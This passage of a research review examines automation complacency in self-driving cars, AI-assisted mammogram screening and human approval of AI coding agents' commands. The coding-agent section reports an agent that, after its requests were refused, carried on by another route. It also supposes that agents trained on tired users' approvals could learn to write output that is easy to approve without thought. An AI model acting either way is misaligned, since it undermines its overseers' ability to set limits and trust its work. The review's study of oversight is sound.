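The Tempe crash supports only part of this sequence. Vasquez put a phone in the console about 15 minutes before she set off, and the show was streaming before the car reached the public road, so she did not start it because the drive had become dull. At most, earlier dull shifts had taught her to expect another. Such a habit can exist without capacity shrinking during a drive, and a rest break would not necessarily stop it.

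### Failing to act with eyes on the road

De Waard and colleagues (1999), in *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the Automated Highway System*, gave 20 people a simulated car that drove itself in a line of traffic. They felt less alert and made less effort than when they drove by hand, and their heart rates also suggested lower effort. When the automation failed and let the gap to another vehicle become dangerously small, only half of the drivers took over. With 20 people, the true share who wouldn't take over could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, but even 30% would be many drivers failing to act when they needed to.

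That experiment could not show whether drivers had missed the danger or had seen it and waited. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, came closer to separating the two. On a test track, 106 people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had received explicit instructions about the car's limits. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

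Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers in those crashes expected the car to deal with the object. Phone use and looking away from the road can't explain the crashes. This is a specific form of over-trust, in which the driver sees the hazard but doesn't realise that she, rather than the car, has to act. The result shows that watching the road is not enough, but it doesn't rule out Young and Stanton's theory, because reduced capacity might produce the same delay.

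It also casts some doubt on the estimate that an attentive operator in Tempe had two to four seconds. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not just because the car had misclassified something. An operator who saw Herzberg would have had to decide whether the car was about to slow down on its own, which would have taken up part of that time. On the other hand, Uber's trainers had programmed cars to make mistakes on a closed course, and the spacecraft experiment suggests that people who have seen one failure are better prepared for the next.

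### Driver assistance on ordinary roads

Many cars sold today steer and control their own speed but still require the driver to supervise them. The NTSB had already cited driver inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes of such cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

Field studies suggest that people take up other activities as they get used to these systems. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, filmed 20 volunteers in loaned cars. After a month, those whose car could steer itself were more than twice as likely as at the start to take both hands off the wheel or turn to a phone or the console. Only ten people drove that car, and drivers tend to switch automation on when the road is easy, so the study can't show how much risk this added. But the increase in these behaviors over four weeks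 resembles the decline that Bailey found across several sessions of simulated flight.

In April 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. Of the 467 crashes it analysed in detail, 211 were frontal collisions with a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. These figures leave out the times a driver responded in time to avoid a crash, so they can't be used to estimate how often supervision fails.

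In August 2025, a Florida jury decided a case about a driver who was doing a second task while using Autopilot. He had dropped his phone and was reaching for it when his Tesla ran through a junction and killed a young woman. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to him and one-third to Tesla, which had to pay about $243 million. In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors had declined to charge Uber.

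In October 2025 the US regulator opened another investigation, into Teslas that had run red lights or entered the wrong lane while a newer system was driving. It set out to examine, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. Even a driver who is watching closely may not react in time if the car suddenly turns into oncoming traffic, and it would be wrong to count that as complacency.

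### Cameras that watch the driver

After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera that chimed when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also sent a report to the operator's supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber limited driving to four hours a shift and at first kept the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The NTSB welcomed the changes, but nobody can tell how much the camera contributed because Uber made them all at once.

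Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) provide better evidence from truck drivers, using a camera that detected signs of drowsiness. Compared with a period in which the camera recorded silently, alarms in the cab cut drowsiness events by about 66%, and alarms combined with feedback from the employer cut them by about 95%. The camera that gave the warnings also counted the events, one of the researchers worked for its manufacturer, and the study measured drowsiness rather than phone use. Still, the difference suggests that much of the benefit depends on someone acting on the reports, and Uber's supervisors had not acted on their recordings.

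Since July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union has needed a system that alerts drivers who look down for more than 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h (31 mph), or more than six seconds at lower speeds.

In Tempe, such an alert would have sounded only about 2.5 seconds before impact, because Vasquez looked down about six seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that she had to be braking fully by about two seconds before impact to stop in time. Slightly later braking might still have prevented the collision, since in Volvo's simulation automatic braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact usually gave Herzberg time to get clear. Even so, Vasquez would have had about a second, at best, to look up, understand what she saw and brake. An alert would have been more useful a lap earlier, during the 26-second glance, if it had led her to stop looking down or brought her to a supervisor's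 attention.

Whether alerts change habits in this way depends on how drivers adapt to them. In September 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, described a month-long study of 14 people who were new to Autopilot. They drove more than 12,000 miles with it and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. As the weeks passed, fewer warnings escalated to a more urgent stage. But drivers also learned the timing of the warnings. They did more unrelated things just before and after a warning, and took their hands off the wheel again sooner once it stopped.

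Those warnings relied mostly on pressure on the steering wheel, and about half of them came while the driver already had a hand on it. A camera-based warning is harder to reset with a quick nudge, but a driver could still learn to look up every three seconds. That would be safer than looking away for 26 seconds, but a driver who looks up only to reset a timer may take in no more than the students who opened every reading and missed what it showed.

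Manufacturers can also loosen the monitoring. In December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company's latest driver-assistance software would let drivers text at the wheel, depending on surrounding traffic. Texting while driving was illegal in nearly every US state, and Tesla still told drivers to supervise the car.

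## Mammogram reading: a useful aid that can also mislead

Breast-screening programmes X-ray large numbers of apparently healthy women, of whom fewer than one in 100 has breast cancer. A trained reader, usually a radiologist, studies each woman's X-rays, called mammograms, and decides whether to recall her for more tests. People easily miss such rare targets, as Mackworth's clock test showed, so European programmes normally have two people read every mammogram. But radiologists are in short supply, and health services hope that computers can take over some of the reading.

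### Cancers the older aid left unmarked

An early British trial tested an aid called R2 ImageChecker, which marked suspicious areas for the reader to examine. On average, the aid made no significant difference to the 50 readers' decisions. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what readers did when the aid was wrong. It used 60 new cases, including 30 cancers. The aid had marked the wrong place on 11 of these cancers and put no marks on another nine.

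Twenty readers from the earlier trial saw these cases with the aid's output, and 19 other readers saw them without it.

| Cases | Correct decisions with the aid | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy women, no marks | 94% | 88% |

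The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers planned the second group only after the first had done surprisingly badly, so they could not assign readers at random. The readers with the aid also did somewhat worse on cancers it had marked correctly, where it should have helped, so they may have been less skilled or more reluctant to recall anyone. Experienced readers later judged that four of the nine unmarked cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those four, the figures were 33% with the aid and 54% without it.

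Alberdi and colleagues offered two explanations. Readers may have searched unmarked mammograms less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something odd and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. The table gives some support to the second, because readers with the aid recalled fewer healthy women as well as fewer women with cancer. For the unmarked cases, the criterion c rises from about 0.6 without the aid to 1.2 with it, while d′ falls only from about 1.1 to 0.7. These rough figures from pooled data suggest that much of the difference came from a greater reluctance to recall.

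That reluctance may have been reasonable. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases had only one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked healthy women, so a missing mark was fairly good evidence that a woman was healthy. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers. Nobody told the readers about the change, and four of the ten who returned a questionnaire thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

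### Wrong output from current AI

Readers can make the same kind of omission error with modern AI. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 cases alone, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The AI missed 14 cancers, and the median share of these that readers found fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they used the AI.

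The study compared each reader's results with and without the AI, so differences in skill between readers can't explain the fall. But everyone read without the AI first, and in the second round they also correctly cleared more of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked (39%, up from 21%). Readers who followed the AI's marks would have done worse on these women.

The scores the AI gave its marks may explain this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they read alone, but only two did with the AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. The readers may also have become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round. It would have been easier to tell these explanations apart if half the readers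 had started with the AI.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers paused to look at 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 when they read alone. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort. Over a 25-second reading, however, the difference is less than one pause, which seems too little to explain the loss of nearly half of the detections.

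The AI probably also affected how readers judged what they saw. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes an experiment in which a mark in the wrong place made people more likely to find a cancer and then mistake it for a harmless mass. The same laboratory has found this effect in some of its experiments but not all.

The British readers had little previous experience with the AI, so months of good results can't have made them careless. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the study, worried that readers who do have that experience might not notice if an update to the AI or the X-ray machine made the results worse. She recommended that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases, which would not depend on the readers' vigilance.

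### Experience and time pressure

Inexperienced readers tend to follow wrong output more often than experienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. These figures show how strongly a suggestion can sway readers, but not how accurate they would have been without one.

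In a 2026 study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues secretly shifted 30% of an AI's ratings by one category. When six radiologists saw the AI's rating before giving their own, they followed the wrong ones 36% of the time. The rate was 42% for the least experienced and 30% for the most experienced, but each group had only two people. The overall rate fell to 18% when the radiologists also saw heatmaps of which parts of the image had influenced the AI. But everyone used the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice may have contributed.

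Experience may protect readers better against false alarms than against missed findings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested readers with false AI findings on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. But the experienced British readers missed many of the cancers that their AI had left unmarked. An expert can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but when the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to draw her attention to it.

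Less specialised readers may gain a lot from AI, so their susceptibility to wrong advice is not a good enough reason to keep it from them. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection close to that of breast specialists.

These studies did not vary time pressure, but a study of tissue samples did. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI made the experts more accurate overall. The researchers defined automation bias as accepting wrong advice after having been right alone, and found a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not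 more common.

The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. For example, an expert who first said 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically end up a little below 50%. Giving the AI this much weight can be sensible, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates tends to be more accurate than either, and a hurried expert has reason to trust her own estimate less. But if the AI's estimate is badly wrong, giving it more weight makes her final answer less accurate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

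### When the gains outweigh the losses

An aid can raise the total number of cancers found even if readers do much worse on the ones it misses. Suppose 1,000 women in a screening programme have cancer and the aid marks 800 of the cancers. Without the aid, a reader would find 85% of those 800 and 60% of the other 200, which are harder to see. With the aid, she would find 93% of the marked cancers but only 35% of the unmarked ones.

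| | Found without the aid | Found with the aid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 cancers the aid marks | 680 | 744 | +64 |
| 200 cancers the aid misses | 120 | 70 | −50 |
| All 1,000 cancers | 800 | 814 | +14 |

The programme finds 14 more cancers, but misses 50 that the reader would have found alone. The example treats every cancer as equally important and assumes that the aid doesn't change how many healthy women the reader recalls for further tests.

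In general, an aid increases the total if

share of cancers marked × gain on those > share missed × loss on those

Here the gain is eight percentage points and the loss is 25, so the aid has to mark at least 76% of cancers for the gain to outweigh the loss. Current AI can fall above or below that threshold, depending on its settings. In a study reported by Imaging Technology News (2025), an AI rated 74.4% of cancers as elevated risk, and 94.0% as either elevated or intermediate risk. With the same gain and loss, a programme that marked only the elevated-risk cases would find four or five fewer of every 1,000 cancers than it would without the aid, while one that marked both groups would find about 60 more.

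But the more generous setting would also flag about 42% of all mammograms, compared with 14% for the stricter one. Readers who see that many marks may start to ignore them, which would reduce the gain. They would also need more time. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers spent 25 seconds on a case with no marks and 34 seconds on a case with four or more.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025) reports that, in radiography, AI feedback raised people's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would improve overall accuracy if it was right more than about 26% of the time. Students' overall accuracy also rose by 4.4 points, but their accuracy on images that showed disease, the most important cases, fell by 3.4.

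### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

A randomised trial in south-west Sweden tested the net benefit of AI on about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had the usual two readings without AI. For the other half, an AI called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many people would read it. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the rules:

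| AI score | Readers | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (low risk) | One | None |
| 8 or 9 (intermediate risk) | One | Available after the reader's own search |
| 10 (high risk) | Two | Available after the reader's own search |

Readers saw the score from the start. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman unless the AI was obviously wrong. They could also refer difficult cases to two radiologists for a joint decision.

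Only about 7% of examinations scored 10, so most women had one reader instead of two. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the other group's 109,692, the same reduction as in the interim results. In effect, the screening programme chose to check less, keeping the second reader for the women most likely to have cancer.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. Screening found 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group with two readers. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so false alarms were no more common in the AI group.

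Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76. About 82 cancers appeared later in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of only 11, which could be due to chance. If both groups had had 93 later cancers, the AI group's percentage would still have been 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from cancers that would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have done any harm. Somewhat reassuringly, the AI group had no more of the mildest early cancers, which are the least likely to need treatment.

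### Did the readers become complacent?

The trial gives good evidence that AI with one or two readers works at least as well as two readers alone. It can't show whether the readers overlooked low-scoring cancers that they would have found without AI. If a low-scoring cancer went unnoticed, the cause could be the lack of a second reader or reduced attention from the first. Distinguishing between these causes would have required a third group of women, with one reader and no AI.

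The readers didn't accept every warning. They recalled only 39% of the women in the riskiest 1%, despite their instructions. But over-trust would be more likely to show up among the low scores, where the researchers wanted readers to be less suspicious. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". Few low-scoring women have cancer, so the design included a stricter criterion for recalling them, even though readers would then miss some cancers that the AI had scored too low.

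The results contain one possible sign of that drawback. Screening with AI found more cancers of every main type except invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. It found 31 of these, compared with 40 without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, and an earlier study did not find that lobular cancers get lower AI scores, but a higher total could hide a drop in detection of one type.

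The AI group's lead in cancers found also grew during the trial, from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial, which implies a lead of more than 50% among the last quarter of women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more as they saw the results of their recalls. Chance probably explains part of such a large increase. If trust did grow, it did not reduce overall detection, but readers could still have become worse at finding the cancers the AI missed.

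Hiding the marks until readers had done their own search was probably a useful precaution. In an experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched first and then saw the marks missed fewer cancers than those who saw the marks immediately, with no more false alarms. When the marks were correct, however, those who searched first missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks immediately. In Sweden the precaution was only partial, because a low score could reassure readers before they began to look.

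### Where the saved time went

One of the main purposes of the Swedish system was to reduce radiologists' workload, but the 44% figure refers to the number of readings, not the time spent on them. Hernström and colleagues expected the saved time to go to "more complex patient-centred tasks", but did not report whether readers spent longer on the remaining mammograms.

An eye-tracking experiment suggests that AI changes where radiologists look more than how long they take to read a mammogram. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Their average reading time was about 30 seconds either way. With AI, they looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%) but spent longer on the cancers (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4). They were also better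 at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Searching this way is efficient when the AI marks the right place, but it leaves less attention for a cancer elsewhere.

If each reading took 30 seconds, the 48,444 readings saved in Sweden would come to about 400 hours, or 25 hours for each of the 16 radiologists over 20 months. That would have been enough to add about 24 seconds to each remaining reading. A hospital could instead use some of the time to give a random sample of low-scoring mammograms a second reading without AI, to help show how many visible cancers the AI and the first reader both miss.

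## Approving an AI coding agent's commands

Unlike radiologists, who read mammograms one after another as their main job, a programmer who supervises an AI coding agent usually has to judge its actions while busy with something else. A coding agent is a program that takes a goal in ordinary language, such as fixing a login page, then edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer to achieve it. Before many of these actions, it displays the command and waits for her to approve or refuse it. She may answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

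Most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, such as one that runs a program's tests. But a command runs as soon as the user approves it, and a bad one can delete a database or publish a password. Approving a harmful command is a commission error, which means following a machine's proposal when it is wrong.

In the 1993 flight task, people could neglect the gauges while they steered. A coding agent stops until the programmer answers its request, so she can't neglect it in the same way, but she can answer with one keystroke. If she approves, the work continues, but if she refuses, she may have to decide what the agent should do instead. Having other work to do may therefore make her more willing to approve a request, and leave her less attention for reading it.

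### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes an experiment it ran. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

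Anthropic reports that 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command they were asked to approve, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
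| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little to the check, catching 6 of the 116 commands it missed. If their refusals had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. Perhaps the commands that got past the check were also the hardest for people to recognise.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. That is only slightly higher than the 3% of all requests that Claude Code's users refuse in ordinary use. The comparison is rough because it involves different people, and users may refuse a harmless command because they have changed their minds. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can tell whether they became worse at distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones or just less willing to refuse.

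The fall could have several causes, as in Mackworth's clock test. One is that the testers learned how rare danger was. Under a standard rule, someone who starts with no idea of the risk and then sees *n* harmless commands should put the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1/(*n* + 2), which is one in seven after five commands and one in 52 after 50. A sensible tester would therefore grow less suspicious. This could justify approving a command without reading it, but not approving one that she has read and understood to be dangerous.

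Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall also comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

### Were the testers complacent?

Anthropic suggests that manual review becomes habitual and that many users approve requests by reflex. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so a habit formed during the long run of harmless requests can explain at most the further 12 percentage points. The testers may have brought the habit from other work, or they may have had other reasons to approve.

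One likely reason is that Anthropic's testers had nothing of their own to lose. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers worked in such an environment, and a programmer who approves everything on a disposable machine may still be very careful with an employer's database.

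Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This makes it less likely that the artificial setting is the whole explanation. However, users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects.

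Another possibility is that testers read the command and didn't see the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports and traces 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of those reports, users had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 (including a few of the same reports), the request gave too little information for users to judge it. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

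Sometimes fully understanding a command isn't enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a user needs may lie outside the action she is judging. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a folder in the morning and asks to publish the folder in the afternoon. The request looks harmless to anyone who has forgotten that the list is in the folder.

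Someone who reads a command carefully but misunderstands it isn't complacent by Parasuraman and Manzey's definition. Anthropic calls its commands clearly dangerous, which counts against misunderstanding as an explanation, but the company could have tested this with a control group by showing the same commands to similar people and asking only whether the commands were dangerous. The unaided group in the spacecraft experiment provided a similar comparison. Recording how long each tester spent on the request would also have helped, since someone who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it.

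The experiment provides little evidence about workload. All the testers had coding to do, but Anthropic didn't vary how demanding it was or compare them with people who only reviewed requests. Some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed blamed time pressure. One who had three hours to deliver code said, "I'm not going to read anything." These accounts make it plausible that workload has an effect, but they can't show how large it is.

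Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment to explain why Claude Code would stop asking most users to approve each action, and it reported that business customers who used the automated check completed about 25% more code changes. That interest is no reason to doubt the counts, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too wide to be due to chance. But Anthropic chose the commands and the setting. It also doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

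The experiment is therefore strong evidence that human approval can be a weak safeguard, but much weaker evidence that complacency is the reason. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment does not necessarily contradict this advice, because someone who knows that a change is important has a reason to read it.

### Is it worth reading every request?

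A check is worth making when it saves more than it costs. If the programmer may fail to recognise a dangerous command, reading a request pays only if

probability of danger × chance of recognising it × loss > cost of reading

Suppose one command in 10,000 would destroy work that takes 40 hours to redo, and reading a request takes ten seconds. If the programmer always recognises a dangerous command, reading saves her an average of 14.4 seconds of rework per request, so she should read them all. If she recognises danger only half the time, reading saves 7.2 seconds, which is less than it takes, and she would do better to approve without looking. Commands that are hard to understand therefore make reading less useful and give her less reason to do it. An interruption that breaks her concentration also gives her less reason to read, because she loses time refocusing.

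These figures include only her own loss. If the command could expose a million customers' records, the loss would be far larger, and she should read every request, even if she often fails to understand them.

People say they adjust their reading in roughly this way. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. If Anthropic's testers were at all typical, people either overestimate how carefully they read or read carefully without recognising danger.

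### Why plans get more scrutiny

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. A user who rejects a plan is often just asking for a different design, so these rates don't measure vigilance. Users who read plans and commands with equal care could still produce these figures if they wanted to change 39% of plans and 3% of commands.

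Even so, plans probably receive more attention. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers put a lot of effort into drafting plans with their agents, because correcting a design at the start was easier than changing the code later. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. One said he just looked at the plan and didn't care "what it does in between".

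A plan is written in terms of what the programmer wants, so she can judge it without working out what a command does. It also usually arrives soon after she sets the task, while she is still thinking about it, whereas a command may arrive 20 minutes later, when she is writing an email.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. This is risky because an agent may depart from its plan or carry out a sensible step in a harmful way. For example, "Remove the old test data" is a reasonable line in a plan, but the command that follows it may delete live data. Researchers could directly measure how differently developers scrutinize plans and commands by putting the same harmful step in a plan for one group and in a command for another.

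### Careful checks that miss the fault

Many developers look mainly at the finished code instead of the agent's individual actions. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works by having 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch. The researchers had told all participants that these tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

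Participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 attempts, although they did some checking beyond the required tests in 65. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

Many of these checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose the mistake, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work wouldn't necessarily do so. In five attempts, participants missed a defect even though they had produced output that exposed it, as some students did in the spacecraft experiment.

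Skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. An employer who blamed all the failures on complacency would overlook the beginners who checked but didn't know what to test.

Showing people more detail about the agent's work doesn't necessarily help them monitor it. In the first of three user studies, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when a display listed the agent's steps at length. Their second study suggested that focusing on the steps gives people useful context but can also give them a reason to rely on the agent too much.

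### Fewer or better-placed requests

Many programmers have already reduced the number of approval requests they get. By June 2026, about half of people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off. The 97% approval rate excludes these decisions, so it understates how many commands people let through unread.

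If people approve by reflex because they see too many requests, seeing fewer should make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this directly with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

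One group had to approve or refuse all 18 of the agent's actions. For a second group, a model automatically approved eight of the necessary actions and left ten to review, including all seven excessive ones. The first group blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and the second 53.9%, so cutting the requests by almost half did not improve the blocking rate.

Based on the vigilance research, we would expect some improvement, because excessive actions made up 70% of the second group's requests and only 39% of the first group's. But excessive actions were already common at 39%, and 18 requests are too few to tire anyone. The actions were also fairly mild. Most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they were glad to have it done. Yan's result is a reason not to assume that fewer requests will always help, but it may not apply to a programmer who sees 200 a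 day.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall they blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. It isn't clear why they were so permissive. Writing the rules may have made them feel safer, although they didn't report feeling more in control than the other groups. Yan also assigned some late recruits to this group only, so the assignment was not fully random.

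Showing people fewer requests can be worthwhile even if they don't become more careful. Suppose a filter sends 90% of dangerous commands and only 5% of harmless ones to the programmer for approval, and lets the rest run. A programmer who used to get 200 requests a day would then see about ten. If she used to catch 13.6% of all dangerous commands, she would now have to catch just over 15% of those she sees to do equally well. That small increase seems feasible with only ten requests to read.

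Which commands a programmer is still asked to approve matters as much as how many. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. Salerno and colleagues suggest a similar approach for coding agents, in which each request would show whether the programmer can undo the action, and irreversible actions would carry stronger warnings.

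Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose matching requests to the operator's workload. Their example is a submarine crew member who must review security alerts alongside other duties. The system would estimate how busy the crew is from data the submarine already records, such as the number of nearby vessels, and hold back less important alerts at busy times. Nobody has tested the idea. Conklin and colleagues warn that it could encourage people to approve whatever still reaches them, so they propose logging everything the system handles alone and requiring operators to review a sample.

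Even a well-placed request is of limited use if the agent can respond to a refusal by pursuing the same idea another way. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after he refused several of an agent's requests, it stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits he had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues want agents to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, a programmer may have to refuse the same idea in several forms, and each refusal takes her more time than an approval would.

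### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) think the problem is more fundamental than the number of requests. They apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, actions and explanations than its user can follow, so she falls back on quick judgments. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at the skills she needs to judge that work. She becomes less able to intervene just as the agent takes on harder tasks.

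Mitchell and colleagues add that users' fatigue could also affect the agent, though they present this as a possibility, not as something they have observed. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user who approves a smooth summary rewards the agent for writing smooth summaries. The next version may then write summaries that are even easier to approve without thinking.

Anthropic's figures suggest that approvals would make a poor training signal. If people approve 97% of harmless commands and 86% of dangerous ones, an approval raises the odds that a command is harmless by only about 12%. A developer could avoid the problem by not treating approvals as evidence of quality, or by independently checking a sample of them.

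The evidence for lasting damage to people's abilities is weaker. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns chatbots, essay writing or older kinds of automation, and some of it is self-reported. The fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, much too fast for programmers to lose their skills. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the gain, but the improvement shows that poor oversight can be reversible, at least over an hour or two. To test for lasting damage, researchers would have to follow programmers for months and have them do some of the work without an agent.

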